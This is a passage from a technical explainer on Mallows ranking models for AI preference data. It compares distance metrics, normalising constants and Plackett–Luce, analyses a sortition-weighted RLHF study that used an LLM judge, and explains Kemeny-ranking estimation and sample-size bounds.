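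The Cayley distance gives the oddest result for preferences. It makes D≻B≻C≻A as probable as B≻A≻C≻D, at 0.074, although the first order puts the worst answer first and the best last. Under the Spearman distance, the probability of D≻B≻C≻A is 0.003. Sørensen, Stein and colleagues (2024) discuss the same pattern with five items in *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model*. They note that two such orders can be close as positions on a genome but are far apart as preferences. They consider the footrule, Kendall and Spearman distances the most appropriate for preference data.

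The Spearman distance can also be interpreted in terms of Mallows's judge. It equals twice the sum, over all reversed pairs, of how many places apart the two answers are in the central ranking. For B≻C≻D≻A, the reversed pairs are A with B, A with C and A with D, which are one, two and three places apart, so the distance is 2(1 + 2 + 3) = 12. A judge whose odds of a wrong verdict are $\phi^{2s}$ for answers $s$ places apart therefore produces the Spearman version of the model. At the value of $\phi$ used above, this judge is wrong about neighbours 38% of the time and about A and D 19% of the time. The judge behind the Kendall version is wrong about every pair 33% of the time. Chen and colleagues base one of their two training losses on the Spearman version.

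### Why the labels must not matter

All six distances are right-invariant, which means that renaming the answers in both rankings leaves the distance unchanged. If A and C swap names, the central ranking becomes C≻B≻A≻D and the long move becomes B≻A≻D≻C, but every entry in the table stays the same. The property is called "right" invariance because renaming the answers amounts to composing both permutations with a third one on the right.

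The letters A, B and C only reflect the order in which a program listed the answers. If a distance were not right-invariant, it would depend on these labels, and shuffling the list could change the estimated agreement among raters. The normalising constant $Z$ could also depend on the central ranking. Suppose that a distance counted every reversed pair involving A twice. For three answers and $\phi=0.5$, $Z$ would be 1.97 if A came first in the central ranking and 1.78 if it came second, so $Z$ would have to be computed separately for each candidate central ranking. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) points out that with a right-invariant distance, one can compute $Z$ in advance for a range of dispersions and reuse it for every central ranking.

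Vitelli and colleagues consider it reasonable in many situations for a distance not to depend on how the items are labelled. A drawback for AI answers is that the distance also does not depend on their content. If B and C are adjacent in a ranking and have nearly the same text, swapping them gives a ranking as far from the original as swapping two adjacent answers that contradict each other.

### Normalising constants

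For the Cayley distance, a product gives $Z$, much as for the Kendall distance. Add the answers one at a time in their central order. The $i$-th answer either takes its own place, with weight 1, or takes the place of one of the $i-1$ earlier answers and sends that answer to the new place, with weight $\phi$. Therefore

$$Z_{\text{Cayley}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+(i-1)\phi\big),$$

which is $1\times1.5\times2\times2.5=7.5$ for four answers and $\phi=0.5$. For the Hamming distance, one can count the rankings directly. If $D_k$ is the number of ways to arrange $k$ answers so that none is in its own place, then

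$$Z_{\text{Hamming}}=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}D_k\,\phi^k,$$

or $1+6\phi^2+8\phi^3+9\phi^4$ for four answers.

The footrule, Spearman and Ulam distances have no comparable formula, but their constants are sums of (number of rankings at distance $d$) × $\phi^d$, so a table of counts is enough to compute them. For the footrule with four answers, $Z=1+3\phi^2+7\phi^4+9\phi^6+4\phi^8$. According to Sørensen and colleagues, the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the counts for up to 60 items under the Ulam distance, 50 under the footrule and 20 under the Spearman distance.

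Zhong (2021), in *Mallows permutation models with L^1 and L^2 distances I*, explains why the footrule and Spearman distances are difficult to work with. Both add up a separate term for each answer, so a ranking's weight is a product of entries from an $n\times n$ table, one from each row and column. $Z$ is the sum of all such products, called the permanent of the table. A permanent is a determinant without the minus signs, but the fast methods for computing determinants depend on those signs, and permanents are hard to compute in general.

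For longer lists, statisticians approximate $Z$. Vitelli and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws rankings from a simpler distribution and reweights each draw to correct for the difference. For very long lists, they use a large-$n$ formula by Sumit Mukherjee. In *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022), Crispino, Mollica and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the exact counts for up to 14 items and extrapolate it to longer lists.

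Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, ignore every ranking that moves an item more than $k$ places. They prove that long moves become exponentially rare under the footrule and Spearman distances, so the omitted rankings add little to $Z$. A program can then go through the items in order, tracking only which nearby places are still free. In a test with the footrule, ten items and $k=3$, the error was about 0.03%. The test used a dispersion equivalent to $\phi=0.14$, which favours truncation because rankings cluster tightly around the centre.

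Rankings of AI answers are usually too short to need any of this. When each prompt has at most nine answers, as in OpenAI's data, a computer can list every ranking once and store the counts. The difficulty of computing $Z$ is therefore a weak reason to choose the Kendall distance here, although it was a strong one for researchers with long lists.

### Choosing a distance for AI answers

The case against the Hamming and Cayley distances is convincing, though it rests on argument. Irurozki, Calvo and Lozano, in *Mallows and generalized Mallows model for matchings*, treat Hamming-based models as models of matchings instead of rankings. In their example, sensors track several players and sometimes confuse two who stand close together, so an error means that a track has the wrong player. In a ranking, the size of the displacement also matters, because an answer that slips from first place to second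 is much closer to correct than one that slips to last.

The Kendall, footrule, Spearman and Ulam distances are harder to choose between, because raters can disagree for different reasons. A rater who reads carelessly will mostly confuse answers of similar quality, which favours the Spearman distance. A rater who notices a factual error in A that everyone else missed will move A from first place to last and leave the others in order. The resulting ranking, B≻C≻D≻A, is nearly six times as probable under Ulam as under Spearman in the comparison above, with Kendall in between.

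Convenience also affects the choice of distance. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) uses the Kendall distance and cites Diaconis's reasons for preferring it, including its interpretability and existing theory. Crispino and colleagues favour the Spearman distance because the best-fitting central ranking then orders the answers by average position. Tang and Feng train language models with another distance, the reverse major index, which gives simple formulas for best choices.

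Alimohammadi and Asgari let the data choose. They replace the square in the Spearman distance with an unknown exponent $\alpha$, so that 1 gives the footrule, 2 gives the Spearman distance and values near 0 approach the Hamming distance. They then estimate $\alpha$ together with the central ranking and the dispersion. The table compares their model with the Kendall version on held-out rankings of ten items:

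| Rankings | Estimated $\alpha$ | Pairs ordered correctly, learned distance | Pairs ordered correctly, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| College football teams | 0.44 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| College basketball teams | 1.10 | 59.9% | 56.4% |
| Types of sushi | 0.76 | 51.6% | 51.1% |

None of the estimates of $\alpha$ is near 2, which counts against the Spearman distance on these data. The sushi rankings are the closest to AI preference data because they record personal taste. On them, the learned distance gained only half a percentage point, and Kendall was slightly better at predicting the favourite (10.6% against 10.2%). The sushi estimate of $\alpha$ also varied widely between random splits (standard deviation 0.38), so it hardly distinguishes the footrule from much flatter penalties.

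No comparable test exists for AI answers. The Kendall distance is a sensible default because it is easy to work with and penalises long moves moderately, but no one has shown that it fits best. A researcher could find out which distance does by taking a dataset with several rankings of the same replies, such as OpenAssistant's, and fitting the competing distances to the original rankings before merging them.

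### Agreement at the top and scatter below

Alimohammadi and Asgari object that the Kendall distance treats a swap of the top two web search results the same as a swap of the 91st and 92nd. Their own distances and all the others above share this fault, because swapping two adjacent items counts the same anywhere in the list.

Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci's 1986 generalised Mallows model addresses this by giving each position its own dispersion. In the model, a rater builds a ranking from the top, choosing the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. At the $j$-th choice, $V_j$ is the number of remaining answers that the central ranking places above the chosen one. A rater who reports C≻A≻D≻B passes over A and B when choosing C, nothing when choosing A, and B when choosing D. The counts 2, 0 and 1 add up to the Kendall distance of 3, because each reversed pair is counted exactly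 once.

With four answers, $V_1$ can take four values, $V_2$ three and $V_3$ two. Every combination gives exactly one of the 24 rankings, so the counts can vary independently. The model gives each its own dispersion:

$$P(\mu)=\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{\phi_j^{\,V_j}}{1+\phi_j+\dots+\phi_j^{\,n-j}}.$$

The denominators multiply to give $Z$, and if all the $\phi_j$ are equal, the formula is the ordinary Mallows model.

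Suppose that raters nearly agree on the best answer but barely distinguish the other three, with $\phi_1=0.1$ and $\phi_2=\phi_3=0.8$. The three denominators are 1.111, 2.44 and 1.8, so $Z=4.880$, close to the 4.922 of the running example. The central ranking is therefore about as probable as before, but the other rankings are not:

| Ranking | $V_1,V_2,V_3$ | $\phi=0.5$ throughout | $\phi_1=0.1$, $\phi_2=\phi_3=0.8$ |
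|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C≻D | 0, 0, 0 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| B≻A≻C≻D | 1, 0, 0 | 0.102 | 0.020 |
| A≻B≻D≻C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| A≻D≻C≻B | 0, 2, 1 | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| B≻C≻D≻A | 1, 1, 1 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

Reversing the whole bottom of the list is now five times as probable as swapping the top two answers. The probability that A comes first rises from 0.533 to 0.900. A beats B with probability 0.906 and C beats D with probability 0.559, whereas the ordinary model must give both pairs the same probability.

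This construction needs a distance that splits into independent parts, which the Kendall and Cayley distances do and the footrule and Spearman distances do not. Crispino and colleagues also include the Hamming distance, but Irurozki and colleagues say that models based on it do not factorise. Its parts are indeed not independent, because if three of four answers are in their central positions, the fourth must be too. Qian and Yu (2019), in *Weighted Distance-Based Models for Ranking Data Using the R Package rankdist*, instead build weights into the Kendall distance itself.

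Estimating the extra dispersions takes more data. *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) describes the generalised model as "in many cases too flexible". With three rankings per prompt, as in OpenAssistant, all three raters may well put the same answer first. The best-fitting $\phi_1$ is then zero, so the model gives zero probability to a fourth rater putting any other answer first. *Optimal Learning of Mallows Block Model* (2019) offers a compromise between one dispersion and $n-1$, in which groups of counts share a dispersion. A developer could also share the dispersions across prompts, since they belong to positions and not to particular answers. Thousands of prompts would then contribute to each estimate, but the model would assume that raters agree as much when ranking answers to a sum as when ranking answers about the best American city to live in.

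## How Mallows differs from score-based models on the same rankings

On a quick check, a Mallows model and a Plackett–Luce model can look identical. Give A, B, C and D the strengths ($e^{r}$) 8, 4, 2 and 1 in Plackett–Luce, and they come first with probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The running example, a Mallows model with $\phi=0.5$, has the same four first-place probabilities. The models also agree on the central ranking and on its reversal, but not on everything in between:

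| Ranking | Distance from A≻B≻C≻D | Mallows | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C≻D | 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| A≻B≻D≻C | 1 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| A≻C≻B≻D | 1 | 0.102 | 0.122 |
| B≻A≻C≻D | 1 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| D≻A≻B≻C | 3 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| B≻C≻D≻A | 3 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| D≻C≻B≻A | 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Adjacent answers keep their order with probability 0.667 in both models. For answers two places apart, the probability is 0.762 under Mallows and 0.800 under Plackett–Luce. A and D are three places apart, and A beats D with probability 0.838 under Mallows and 0.889 under Plackett–Luce.

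Such differences are hard to detect. Suppose the rankings came from this Mallows model and a researcher knew both models' parameters. The researcher would still need an average of nearly 60 rankings of the same four answers, compared with the three per prompt that OpenAssistant collected, before the data were 20 times as probable under Mallows as under Plackett–Luce.

### One choice at a time

In both Plackett–Luce and Mallows, a rater can build the ranking from the top, one choice at a time. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander call this repeated selection in *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023). Each remaining answer's weight is its fixed strength in Plackett–Luce, whereas in Mallows it is $\phi$ raised to the number of remaining answers placed above it in the central ranking.

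Suppose the rater picks B first, which has probability 4/15 in both models. In Plackett–Luce, the remaining strengths are 8, 2 and 1, so A comes next with probability 8/11. In Mallows, C moves up into B's place, so the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and A comes next with probability 4/7. If the rater picks A first instead, the remaining strengths are 4, 2 and 1, which are in the same proportions as the Mallows weights. The two models therefore give the same probability to each of the eight rankings, out of 24, in which every pick is either the best or the worst of what remains.

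A central ranking shows which of two answers is better but, unlike a score, not by how much. If A were ten times as strong, Plackett–Luce would raise its chance of coming first from 0.533 to 0.920, but the central ranking would still be A≻B≻C≻D. The only way to raise A's chance in a Mallows model with that ranking would be to lower $\phi$, which would also make raters more certain about the order of C and D. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) describes the same contrast in terms of noise. It treats Plackett–Luce as a model in which raters add random noise to every answer's score and sort by the result, and places Mallows outside that class.

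The direction of choice also matters in Plackett–Luce. A rater who chooses from the top down puts the worst answer first with probability 0.067, but puts the best answer, A, last with probability only 0.025. A rater who works from the bottom up, discarding answers with probability inversely proportional to their strength, puts A last with probability 0.067. Seshadri and colleagues note that this kind of repeated elimination generally leads to a different family of distributions. In Mallows, both directions give the same result, so a developer does not have to know which one raters used.

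### Near-ties and clear outliers

Unlike a Mallows model with $\phi=0.5$, Plackett–Luce can represent raters who split evenly between B and C. If both answers have a strength of 3, B beats C half the time, and A still beats D with probability 0.889. If raters report ties outright, an extension of Plackett–Luce can use them. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes a software package that fits this extension.

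Outliers cause the opposite problem. Suppose that 95% of raters put A first and have no shared view about the rest. A score-based model describes this exactly with strengths of 57, 1, 1 and 1. A Mallows model needs $\phi\approx0.05$ to match A's first places, which also makes 95% of raters agree on the order of C and D. Fligner and Verducci's generalised model can handle an outlier at the top but does badly with one at the bottom. If D is poor and the other three are about equally good, keeping D out of first place requires a small $\phi_1$, which also keeps B and C out.

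The flexibility of scores is a drawback when there are few rankings. Suppose three raters report A≻B≻C≻D, A≻C≻B≻D and A≻B≻D≻C. All three put A first, so the Plackett–Luce likelihood keeps rising as A's strength grows. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that strength is infinite, which implies that a fourth rater would certainly put A first too. The package in *Modelling rankings in R* keeps every estimate finite by adding comparisons with a hypothetical item. The best-fitting Mallows model has $\phi=0.21$ and gives A a probability of 0.79 of coming first. The probability is lower because the same $\phi$ applies to all four items, so disagreements about B, C and D also add uncertainty about A. This is reasonable unless A really is far better than the others.

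### Counting parameters

Alimohammadi and Asgari consider it an advantage of Mallows that its number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of items, as it does in Plackett–Luce. The comparison is a little unfair because it overlooks the difficulty of estimating the central ranking in Mallows. With ten answers, Plackett–Luce requires estimating nine score gaps, while Mallows requires estimating one dispersion parameter and choosing a central ranking from 3,628,800 candidates. Vitelli and colleagues consider both models flexible, Plackett–Luce because its parameters are continuous and Mallows because the researcher can choose the distance.

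The count matters even less for language models, where a neural network produces the parameters for each prompt. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) writes such a model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts the parameters for input $x$ and $f$ turns them into a distribution over rankings. For Plackett–Luce, $g$ outputs one positive number per answer, while for Mallows it outputs an ordering and a single number. Training adjusts a network in small steps, but an ordering can't change gradually. Seshadri and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Plackett–Luce with a standard gradient method but had to pick the central ranking for Mallows separately, using a greedy approximation.

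### Adding or removing an answer

Under Plackett–Luce, deleting an answer from every ranking leaves the strengths of the other answers unchanged, and the shortened rankings still follow a Plackett–Luce model. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* calls this property marginal consistency. It follows from Luce's choice axiom, which states that the probability of choosing an answer from a smaller set equals the probability of choosing it from the full set, given that the choice falls within the smaller set.

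Mallows lacks this property. Deleting B from the running example leaves A≻D≻C with probability 0.229 and C≻A≻D with 0.152. Each is one swap from A≻C≻D, so any three-answer Mallows model with that centre would make them equally probable. Deleting A or D still leaves a Mallows model, because the remaining answers are adjacent in the original central ranking. A developer who estimates $\phi$ from four answers and then trains on only the best and third-best can't simply reuse the estimate.

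Neither model handles duplicates well, which matters because a language model often gives nearly the same answer twice. If a copy of B were added to the running example and the raters who favour B simply split between the two copies, A's chance of coming first would stay at 0.533 and C's at 0.133. In Plackett–Luce, the copy adds a strength of 4, so these chances fall to 0.421 and 0.105. In Mallows, with the copy just below B in the central ranking, A's chance falls only to 0.516, but C's falls by about half, to 0.065.

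### Tests on real rankings

Alimohammadi and Asgari tested Plackett–Luce and Mallows models on lists of ten items. On football rankings, Plackett–Luce ordered 53.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.6% for Mallows with the Kendall distance. It did worse than Mallows on basketball (49.5% against 56.4%) and sushi (48.2% against 51.1%). Alimohammadi and Asgari suggest overfitting as a possible reason for the poor basketball result, but it is unlikely to explain the sushi result, where the model had only nine free scores and about 4,000 training rankings.

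Seshadri and colleagues also fitted Plackett–Luce to 5,000 sushi rankings. Its average held-out log-likelihood was −14.24 per ranking, clearly better than the −15.10 from treating all orderings as equally likely. Mallows scored only −22.23. This low score very likely comes from how the model was fitted, since Mallows with $\phi=1$ treats all orderings as equally likely and would have scored −15.10. The researchers themselves note that Mallows performed poorly "at least fit this way".

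The losing model in each study, then, was probably fitted badly, so together the studies don't show which model describes preferences better. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* cites an earlier comparison on rankings of potatoes in which Mallows did better and Plackett–Luce gave a less certain consensus. None of these comparisons used rankings of AI answers.

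### Five language models and one judge

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) fits both kinds of model to rankings of AI answers. Its main subject is whose preferences a language model learns. Raters are usually whoever signs up, so the paper borrows sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies.

The raters came from PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics along with their scores for chatbot answers. The LEXIMIN algorithm set up a lottery over panels of 145 raters, with quotas so that each panel roughly matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Among lotteries that meet the quotas, LEXIMIN picks the one that makes the lowest chance any rater has of being selected as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This protects people from scarce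 groups and gives raters with the same relevant attributes the same chance.

The authors then compared five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, training all but the first with DPO:

| Version | Raters | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | none |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| US-Rep (PRISM's own US-representative subset) | 230 | 9,541 |
| Hard Panel (one panel drawn from the lottery) | 145 | 5,737 |
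| Soft Panel (everyone, weighted by chance of selection) | 1,394 | 57,750 |

The last two are closely related. Let $w_i$ be rater $i$'s chance of selection and $L_i(\theta)$ the average DPO loss on that rater's pairs. The Hard Panel loss is the average of $L_i$ over the panel's members, and its expected value over the lottery is

$$\frac{1}{145}\sum_i w_i\,L_i(\theta),$$

because rater $i$ is on the panel with probability $w_i$. This is exactly the Soft Panel loss, so Soft Panel trains on the average of all the panels that the lottery could have drawn.

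Sana and colleagues evaluated the five versions using a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 US adults had helped write in an earlier project by proposing rules and voting on them. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause. Each version answered all 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst. It did this five times per question, with the answers in a new random order each time, which produced 15,000 complete rankings.

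Five models have only 120 possible central rankings, so these were all checked before the dispersion was estimated. The best fit was Hard Panel ≻ US-Rep ≻ Soft Panel ≻ Full PRISM ≻ Base. The same ranking fit best in all 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are new datasets drawn with replacement from the original rankings. Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and three voting rules also produced this order. The agreement suggests the calculations are correct, but all six methods summarise the same rankings, so it isn't independent evidence that the order is right.

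### Reading the fitted dispersion

The paper's appendix gives $\phi=0.219$ and a held-out log-likelihood of −14,107.4. The 0.219 makes sense as the $\lambda$ in $e^{-\lambda d}$, which gives $\phi\approx0.80$ as the factor by which each reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability. If that factor were 0.219, neighbours in the central ranking would keep their order 82% of the time, but Hard Panel beat US-Rep in 57.6% of rankings and Soft Panel beat Full PRISM in 52.0%. With $\phi\approx0.80$, a Mallows model reverses 4.10 of the ten pairs on average, close to the 4.12 implied by the study's Bradley–Terry scores. This dispersion is 0.82 on the normalised scale of Boehmer and colleagues, where 1 means completely random rankings.

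The held-out likelihood tells the same story. If the authors held out a fifth of the rankings, random guessing would score −14,362.5. The Mallows fit would then have raised the typical probability of a held-out ranking from 1 in 120 to about 1 in 110. They report no such figure for Plackett–Luce, which would have allowed a direct comparison. The win rates allow a rougher one, using the Plackett–Luce scores in the appendix and $\phi=0.80$ for Mallows:

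| Result | In the rankings | Plackett–Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel beats US-Rep | 0.576 | 0.565 | 0.555 |
| Hard Panel beats Full PRISM | 0.618 | 0.586 | 0.625 |
| Soft Panel beats Full PRISM | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.555 |
| Base beats another version, on average | 0.372 | 0.326 | 0.393 |

The Plackett–Luce scores show a leader (0.375), three versions close together (0.113, 0.071 and 0.026) and an outlier (−0.584). Mallows has to space all five evenly, so it exaggerates Soft Panel's narrow lead over Full PRISM and makes Base look better than it was. But Plackett–Luce makes Base look worse than it was, by a wider margin, and also underestimates Hard Panel's lead over Full PRISM, so neither model clearly describes the rankings better.

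### Scatter between questions

GPT-5.2 was quite consistent, although a dispersion of 0.80 suggests a judge who is close to guessing. The average Kendall's τ between its rankings of the same question was 0.776. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently, so its rankings agreed on about 89% of pairs on average. Two independent draws from the pooled Mallows model would agree on only 52%.

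The order of the five versions probably changed from question to question. Hard Panel may have given the best answer to one question and the worst to another, while the judge reported much the same order each time it saw the same answers. Pooling all the questions turns these differences into scatter around a single central ranking. If each question had its own central ranking, a dispersion of about 0.15 would produce the observed τ. It would also give a Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of about 0.68 for the best answer, and the study found 0.710. The pooled consensus is still a fair indication of which version does best overall, but it is a poor guide to any one question. Under the fitted model, the judge would report exactly that order only 2.3% of the time.

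High agreement within a question doesn't prove that the answers differed in quality. The judge was one model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so it could have repeated the same arbitrary preference five times. Sana and colleagues checked for two obvious biases and found them small. The longer answer won 53.7% of comparisons, and an answer's place in the prompt had little effect on its rank.

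The repetition also makes the bootstrap look more decisive than it is. The authors resampled single rankings, as though the five rankings of a question were independent. When they resampled whole questions to estimate the win rates, the 95% interval for Soft Panel against Full PRISM was 0.506 to 0.534, which narrowly excludes an even split.

### What the panel result can support

In the training comparison, Hard Panel and Soft Panel give every rater equal say before any demographic weighting, however many pairs the rater supplied, while Full PRISM uses the pairs unweighted. Some of Soft Panel's small advantage could therefore come from weighting raters equally rather than from representativeness. All the trained versions also received 3,538 updates, so Hard Panel went through its small dataset about 20 times and Full PRISM went through its own twice. When Hard Panel and US-Rep were retrained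 for fewer steps, so that their weights changed about as much as those of the other two, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly.

The panel represented the US better by demographics than by location. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, and 27 were in the UK. The results come from a single panel, so another draw might have done better or worse. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, and no one checked whether people would have ranked the answers the same way.

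A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". Hard Panel remains the best version on PRISM, but Soft Panel is more competitive where selecting a panel discards a lot of higher-quality data.

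## Fitting the model to complete rankings

The form of the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed rankings under given parameters, explains why Sana and colleagues could find the central ranking before the dispersion. Suppose that $m$ raters independently report complete rankings $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ of the same answers. Multiplying their probabilities gives

$$L(\mu_0,\phi)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu_i,\mu_0)}}{Z(\phi)}=\frac{\phi^{\,D(\mu_0)}}{Z(\phi)^{m}},\qquad D(\mu_0)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}d(\mu_i,\mu_0).$$

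The central ranking affects the likelihood only through the exponent $D$, because $Z$ is the same for every centre. For any $\phi$ below 1, a smaller exponent means a larger likelihood, so the best central ranking is the one with the smallest total distance from the data. This is the Kemeny ranking, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959.

To find $\phi$, take the logarithm, $D\log\phi-m\log Z(\phi)$, and set its derivative to zero:

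$$\frac{\phi\,Z'(\phi)}{Z(\phi)}=\frac{D(\mu_0)}{m}.$$

Since $Z$ is the sum of $\phi^d$ over all rankings, the left side is the sum of $d\,\phi^d/Z$, which is the model's mean distance. The right side is the mean distance in the data, so the best $\phi$ makes the two equal. The model's mean distance rises steadily from zero at $\phi=0$ to half of all pairs at $\phi=1$, so the solution can be found by interval-halving, as with norm-$\phi$. A solution always exists because a rater who disagrees with a ranking about a pair agrees with its reversal. Either the ranking or its reversal therefore disagrees with the raters on at most half of the pairs on average. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest mean distance of any ranking, so its mean distance is also at most half of all pairs.

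### Ten raters and three answers

Suppose ten raters rank only A, B and C. Five report A≻B≻C, two report B≻A≻C, two report A≻C≻B and one reports C≻B≻A. Seven put A above B, nine put A above C, and seven put B above C.

If A≻B≻C is the centre, three raters disagree with it on A and B, one on A and C, and three on B and C, for a total distance of 7. The total is 11 for B≻A≻C and A≻C≻B, 19 for B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B, and 23 for C≻B≻A. A≻B≻C has the smallest total, so it is the centre, and the mean distance is 0.7.

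The insertion procedure gives the model's mean distance as the average number of answers that B and C each move above:

$$\frac{\phi}{1+\phi}+\frac{\phi+2\phi^2}{1+\phi+\phi^2}=0.7.$$

The solution is $\phi\approx0.37$. Mallows's judge would then be wrong in 27% of single comparisons.

### Finding the central ranking

The ten raters' majority verdicts, A≻B, A≻C and B≻C, form the ranking A≻B≻C. Whenever majority verdicts form a ranking, it is the Kemeny ranking, because it disagrees with as few raters as possible on every pair. Majority verdicts can also form a cycle. If three raters report A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities. Each of the three reported rankings contradicts only one, so all three tie for the best centre, with a total distance of 4.

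Many answers can produce many overlapping cycles, and reversing one verdict to break a cycle can create another. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of answers. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that the problem remains NP-hard with only four rankings. The difficulty comes from the number of answers, since adding raters only changes the counts for each pair.

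This hardly matters for the four to nine answers that OpenAI's raters ordered. Nine answers have 362,880 possible centres, and checking each one takes 36 additions, so a computer can check them all quickly with about 13 million additions. Dynamic programming takes even less computation. It finds the best order for each of the 512 subsets of the nine answers, starting with the smallest. To order A, B, C and D, it tries each answer in last place and adds the disagreements with raters that this placement creates to the total for the best order of the other three. The best order of A, B and C does not depend on where D goes, so the program finds it only once.

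For longer lists, researchers use integer programming, in which a solver chooses whole-number values that minimise a cost. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ is above answer $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_{ij}$ be the number of raters who put $i$ above $j$. The solver then minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(c_{ij}\,w_{ji}+c_{ji}\,w_{ij}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{ij}+c_{ji}=1,\qquad c_{ij}+c_{jk}+c_{ki}\ge1.$$

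The cost is the total distance from the data. The last condition, which applies to every three answers in both directions, rules out cycles.

Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, fix the order of as many pairs as possible before the solver starts. Suppose that most raters prefer A to B, but a candidate ranking puts B above A with other answers in between. We can correct this by moving B to just below A or A to just above B. Either move satisfies the majority on A and B but may go against majorities involving the answers in between. If the majority for A is large enough to outweigh any such loss in a weighted average of the two moves, at least one of them must reduce the total distance, so no Kemeny ranking can put B above A.

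In simulations with 500 items, ten rankings and $\phi=0.9$, this test settled 98.3% of the pairs in less than half a second. Phung and Hamel also generated 2,400 sets of rankings of 100 items. Both their method and a commercial solver found the Kemeny ranking within five minutes in all but four cases. Those four all had only five raters and $\phi=0.98$. So the Kemeny ranking can usually be found even for lists ten times as long as those in annotation.

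Sorting the answers by Borda count is faster but approximate. An answer gets one point each time a rater places another answer below it. In the example, A has 16 points, B has 10 and C has 4, which gives the right centre. The method can fail when a minority ranks the majority's favourite far down. If three raters report A≻B≻C and two report B≻C≻A, B beats A by 7 points to 6, although the Kemeny ranking is A≻B≻C. Swapping adjacent answers for as long as this reduces the total distance corrects this case in one step, but in general it can stop at a ranking that is not the best.

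Another approach, used by Alimohammadi and Asgari, is to find the centre with the footrule, even though their model may then estimate a different distance. With the footrule, how much an answer adds to the total distance in a given position does not depend on where the other answers go. Finding the centre is then an assignment problem, matching answers to positions to minimise the total distance, which fast exact methods can solve. Alimohammadi and Asgari prove that, for their family of distances, the result converges to the true centre as the number of rankings grows, but this family does not include the Kendall distance.

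A Kemeny ranking need not be unique. In an example by Phung and Hamel with eight items and four voters, eight rankings tie with a total distance of 35. The estimate of $\phi$ is the same for all eight because it depends only on that total. Ties are especially likely when the number of raters is even, since raters can then split equally on a pair. Reporting only one of the tied rankings as the centre hides this uncertainty.

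### How many raters are enough

The Kemeny ranking best fits the data, but it can differ from the true centre of the model that generated them. If the majority orders every pair of answers as the true centre does, the Kemeny ranking must equal the centre, so the probability of an error is at most the sum of the probabilities that each pair's majority is wrong. With $\phi=0.5$, a rater reverses two answers that are neighbours in the true centre with probability 1/3. By this bound, 39 raters are enough to recover the order of four answers with 95% probability, and 53 are enough for nine.

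The number of raters needed is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of answers, because the risk of ordering each pair wrongly shrinks exponentially with the number of raters, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of answers. Ioannis Caragiannis, Ariel Procaccia and Nisarg Shah established this logarithmic growth.

Tang (2018), in *Mallows Ranking Models*, gives an explicit upper limit on the probability of error. With $\lambda=-\log\phi$ and $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, it is

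$$P(\hat\mu_0\neq\mu_0)\le(n-H_n)\,n!\,\Big(\cosh\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^{-m}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_0$ is the fitted centre, and $\cosh s=(e^s+e^{-s})/2$ is the hyperbolic cosine. For four answers and $\phi=0.5$, the formula guarantees a 95% probability that the fitted centre is correct only with at least 116 raters. It overestimates the risk of error because it adds up the risks of all the wrong rankings, although many of them share the same mistakes. But Tang also derives a lower limit on the probability of error that shrinks by the same factor with each additional rater, so the exponential rate is right. The number of raters needed depends more on the dispersion than on the length of the list. At $\phi=0.8$, Tang's formula requires more than nine times as many raters as at $\phi=0.5$.

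Three raters, as in OpenAssistant's settings, are far too few to recover the exact order reliably at this dispersion. The fitted centre is right only if at least two of the three prefer A to B and at least two prefer C to D. These two events are independent in a Mallows model and each has probability 0.741, so the fitted order of the four answers is exactly right at most 55% of the time, though it may still be close to the true order.

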